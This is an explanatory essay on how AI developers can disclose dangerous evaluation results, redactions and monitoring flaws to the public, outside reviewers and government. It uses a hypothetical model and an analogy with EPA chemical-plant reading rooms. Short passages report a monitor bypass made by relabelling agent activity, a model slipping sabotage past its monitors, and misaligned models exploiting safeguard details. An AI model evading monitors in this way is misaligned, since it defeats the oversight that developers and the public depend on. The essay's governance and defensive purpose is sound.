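The most serious reason to withhold information is that it would help someone attack other people. In Heron's biology test, the dangerous parts are the questions, the model's best answers and the prompts that produced them. Delaying publication doesn't make them safer, because a technique for growing a pathogen will still work next year. Publishing only a summary does, because a score of 63% doesn't teach anyone laboratory work. A breakdown by topic would need more care. If Heron scored 90% on one stage of the work and 30% on another, an attacker could see where the model was most useful. Delay does help with software flaws, because developers can fix them. The company can usually publish a flaw in full once most users have installed the patch.

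Publication can also weaken the company's own safeguards. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single setting could relabel an AI agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitors entirely. Publishing a description of that flaw is dangerous until the company repairs it. After that, the description mainly helps other companies look for the same mistake. Anthropic fixed another flaw, which had left some agents unmonitored, within 24 hours. A company that withholds details of a weakness for this reason should therefore be able to say when it expects to publish them. Anthropic disclosed the failure of its biological filters about four months after they were working again, according to The Next Web, so attackers could no longer exploit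 it.

Delaying publication doesn't help with a weakness that nobody knows how to fix, such as Astra's ability to get some sabotage past its monitors. The company can report how often the monitors fail without describing the methods that beat them. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on internally deployed models, point out that misaligned models, like human attackers, could use details of safeguards. They see less danger in describing how a company trains a model to behave well, because this rarely exposes a specific gap.

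Trade secrets include training methods, data and how a company divides its computing power. A short delay in publishing them gives little protection, because a competitor could still copy a good training method a year later. Publishing a summary is usually enough, since readers seldom need to know the method to judge how dangerous Heron is. If the method made the model's reasoning harder to monitor, readers would need to know something about it, and a reviewer should then see the method and publish its effect on the risk. Companies can also have less respectable motives for secrecy. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, mentions the allegation that openness about training data could reveal copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits.

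Rivals may speed up after learning a single fact. If Heron's company announces that it has moved half its computing power to internal research, competitors may rush to do the same, even though the announcement reveals no method. Publishing only a summary doesn't prevent this, because the fact itself alarms them. Delay works better, since the news matters less once rivals have seen Heron on sale or built something similar. For a model that the company never sells, the wait could be long. Anthropic chose to disclose its unreleased Model 2 without waiting. Charnock and colleagues would publish rough computing figures where possible. If even those could start a race, they would give the figures only to regulators or to reviewers who had signed confidentiality agreements.

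News about a model can also move share prices. A cancelled launch may cost the developer's investors money, and a report that Heron can break into a particular company's software may cost that company's investors money. Publishing only a summary doesn't solve this problem either. A delay of hours or days is normally enough for the developer to confirm the news and release it to everyone at once. Giving reviewers and officials earlier access creates another problem, because they could trade on the information before the public hears it. Anthropic's policy bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, but they could still own shares in a chip maker or a competitor, so a trading ban would have to cover those too.

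### Deciding who sees what

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, except where sharing information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They said they would share those details with trusted actors, including their home governments. In a paper on what this should mean before and during training, Belfield covers eight kinds of information: the dates of the training run, its computing power, the data, the expected abilities, the plans for monitoring the run, the location and ownership of the computers, their security, and who will test the model and for how long.

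Belfield considers the testing plans the easiest to publish, since companies already name their testers in system cards. On security, a company might tell the public only whether it considers its protection good enough to meet its commitments. It would tell the government how it vets staff, guards its buildings and ranks on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. The location of the computers may be less secret than companies suppose. Satellite images can show gas turbines and power lines, and Belfield argues that a site using a gigawatt of power makes economic sense only for training a frontier model.

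Belfield sets out the arguments for and against publishing the dates, computing power, data and expected abilities, but doesn't decide between them. The paper does contain an argument for publishing these items together. A model's abilities depend roughly on how much computing power and data go into it, so an expert can check the company's forecast against the size of the training run. If Heron's company forecast modest abilities from an enormous run, people would ask why. But if it published the forecast and gave the other figures only to the government, only officials could notice the mismatch.

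The paper on internally deployed models sorts information by subject, and matches the harms of disclosure with remedies. The table condenses its main suggestions.

| Subject | Examples | Possible harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; the share of computing power they use | Rivals learn the company's strategy and speed up | Publish some facts after a short delay; give rough computing figures, or exact ones in confidence |
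| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Rivals learn working methods; critics object to the lack of oversight | Publish a general description; give details to trusted reviewers |
| Safety mitigations | Monitors; attempts to fool them | Attackers find gaps | Publish a general description; send specifics through secure channels |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; responses to bad behaviour | Poor internal processes become public | Publish a summary; let reviewers keep sensitive findings confidential |

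Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think have large benefits and few risks. The company would describe its safety mitigations and how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models. It would also report which worrying behaviours it monitors, how it would respond to them, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. They want a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days.

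Some of the harms in the table amount only to embarrassment. As Charnock and colleagues argue, confidentiality may persuade a reluctant company to let reviewers in. The company may then fix the problems they find. But if Heron's company has no effective limits on who can use the model, the public has a strong interest in knowing. A company that can treat unfavorable findings as sensitive will tend to publish the favorable ones and share the rest only with reviewers.

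### Heron's result in three versions

Suppose Heron's 63% came from answering 126 of 200 pathogen questions correctly. The company could divide the result like this.

| | Public | Outside reviewers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 126 out of 200, with the 60% threshold and the range over five runs | The same, plus scores for each stage of laboratory work | Same as reviewers |
| Questions | The skills tested, who wrote the questions, and two harmless examples | All 200, on a company computer | All 200, with notes on the most dangerous |
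| Method | How many attempts Heron had, and with which tools | The exact prompts | The exact prompts, and access to the model |
| Answers | None | A random sample, and every answer the biologists disputed | All of them |
| Filter | The share of attacks that succeeded before and after the patch | The kinds of attack that succeeded | The attacks themselves |
| Finding | Heron is over the High threshold; the main reasons the biologists disagreed | The biologists' written opinions | Same as reviewers |
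| What is missing | A list of what the company withheld, why, and when it will reconsider | Only what the law forbids the company to share | Nothing |

The university biologist could see from the two sample questions that the test looked too easy and ask to join the reviewers. She would have no reason to ask if she saw only the score. The government gets the most detail because officials can act on it. For example, they could warn companies that make synthetic DNA or compare Heron's answers with classified research.

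### Chemical accidents and the reading rooms

The US government has used tiers of access for chemical-plant accident scenarios since 2000. Under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must prepare a plan that includes a worst-case accident scenario. For example, a scenario might include estimates of how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people live within that distance. The first plans were due in June 1999, and about 15,000 plants submitted them. The EPA originally intended to put the plans online so that residents could press for safer plants and emergency services could prepare.

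The FBI and the chemical industry objected to putting the scenarios online. People could already find out that a town had a chlorine tank, but a searchable national database would let a terrorist rank plants by the number of people an attack might kill. The EPA decided in late 1998 not to post the scenarios, but anyone could still have obtained them with a freedom-of-information request and posted them. In August 1999 Congress blocked such requests for a year and ordered the government to study the risks and benefits of access. In August 2000 the EPA and the Justice Department issued rules that put paper copies in at least 50 government reading rooms around the country.

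Reading rooms remain the main way for the public to see the scenarios. A visitor who shows identification may read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country, plus those for any plants that could affect the emergency-planning district where the visitor lives or works. Visitors can take notes but can't make photocopies. State and local officials can obtain scenarios for official use, and a company can publish its own. The rules also provide for a service that tells people whether an address might be in a danger zone.

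The monthly limit fits the security argument, because the main danger came from comparing thousands of plants, but it also makes useful comparisons hard. A journalist can't easily find the most dangerous plants in a state, or show that some plants in an industry have switched to a safer chemical while others haven't. A parent who wants to know whether a leak could reach a school may have to travel to another city during office hours and copy figures by hand. No one can say how many attacks the restrictions prevented, if any.

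After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA also took the rest of the plans, which were less sensitive, off its website. It opened an online tool with much of that information in 2024, then removed the tool in April 2025. Heron's company could sensibly use a reading room for its 200 questions, but it should say in advance which other parts of the test will stay public.

### Checking what a company has removed

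Readers of a risk report may not know that anything is missing, whereas residents near a chemical plant at least know that a scenario exists, because the law requires one. Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose each redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason. The contents list of its February 2026 risk report, for instance, includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]". The policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redaction, but allows others.

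Anthropic asks external reviewers who have read the redacted passages whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions, whether the redactions balance Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the passages matter to any disagreement they have with the report. Reviewers must protect confidential information such as a model's design, size and cost, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

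METR did this kind of check before the current policy existed. Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text from a pilot report on sabotage risk (Anthropic, 2025), and METR found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). METR later received the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed its redactions too (METR, 2026).

The policy requires a full outside review only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold therefore needs no outside review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The requirement would protect readers better if heavy redaction alone triggered it.

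In METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the four participating companies had more control over what readers saw. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose before it wrote the public report. They couldn't block the public report and saw a draft only a week before publication. But they could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Readers therefore have METR's assurance that nothing else important is missing, but they can't tell how much the companies removed or what kind of information it was.

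METR gave a better account of an earlier set of redactions, though only in an online comment. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted from its public evaluation of GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. Every redacted report could include a list like this, since it is only a few lines long and reveals no secrets.

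Reviewers can check more if they work inside the company. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's and can test monitoring systems, interview staff and read internal records. In *Embedded Assessments*, Charnock and colleagues compare four ways to report the results: publish nothing, announce only that the assessment took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the evidence. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove a few defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable.

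Early assessments gave companies more power than that. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. Their report described the significance of the redactions, but the investigators had no right to publish a finding that OpenAI wanted to keep private.

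### When the reviewer and the company disagree

Under all of these arrangements, a reviewer can publish an objection, but the company decides whether to launch Heron. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) published criticisms of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR found weak reasoning in several places and disagreed most about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment testing was, which affects how much a good result proves.

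A company may also change its report after a review. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and published its original review alongside an updated one that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR promised to review the report again if any further changes materially affected its opinions.

The company and the reviewer may also disagree about a redaction. Suppose Heron's company removes the biologists' opinions, citing safety, but the reviewer thinks it did so to hide their doubts. The reviewer can write that the redaction is unjustified and affects the conclusion, without revealing what the biologists wrote. Customers and journalists then know which text to ask for, but only the company can restore it.

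*Embedded Assessments* proposes that evaluators take serious disputes first to the senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. Charnock and colleagues expect the last step to be difficult while assessments are voluntary, because companies can decline to take part. METR's public report on its embedded work at Anthropic doesn't describe any formal procedure like this.

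Some agreements could instead include an exit clause that lets the company block publication of the findings, as long as a public notice gives the purpose and dates of the assessment. If Heron's company used such a clause, readers would learn that evaluators had visited in May and might assume they had found no problems. The notice should therefore also disclose that the company blocked publication.

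### Whether the public has to trust insiders

Sharing information only with selected reviewers can leave the public dependent on a small group of people who need one another's cooperation. METR acknowledged that its working relationships with companies influenced the *Frontier Risk Report*. It objected only to the more important redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour about these compromises helps readers judge the report. But a reviewer that criticises companies more freely may not get access next time.

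Even a fearless reviewer may see only what the company chooses to show. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic's risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by the August report "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Members of Congress can have the same difficulty. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), the congressman complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered several questions about its models' cyberattacks, including whether the three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

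These are good reasons to keep the confidential tiers small, but not to publish the pathogen questions, so the public will have to trust somebody about those. It would have to trust the company less if someone else chose the reviewers. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice, which is some protection, but a regulator could appoint reviewers without any say from the company. Reviewers also need to be able to look beyond the files the company prepares for them. Charnock and colleagues propose giving embedded evaluators any relevant information they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing.

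Most redactions could also have an expiry date. Heron's company might publish each flaw in its filter 90 days after fixing it, and its computing figures a year after launch, unless it gave a new reason for secrecy that a reviewer accepted. Readers could then check whether the company's reasons were honest and whether the reviewer was right to accept them. The pathogen questions may never be safe to publish, so readers may never be able to check the reviewers' judgment of them. The company should therefore have the least say over who reviews that part of the test.
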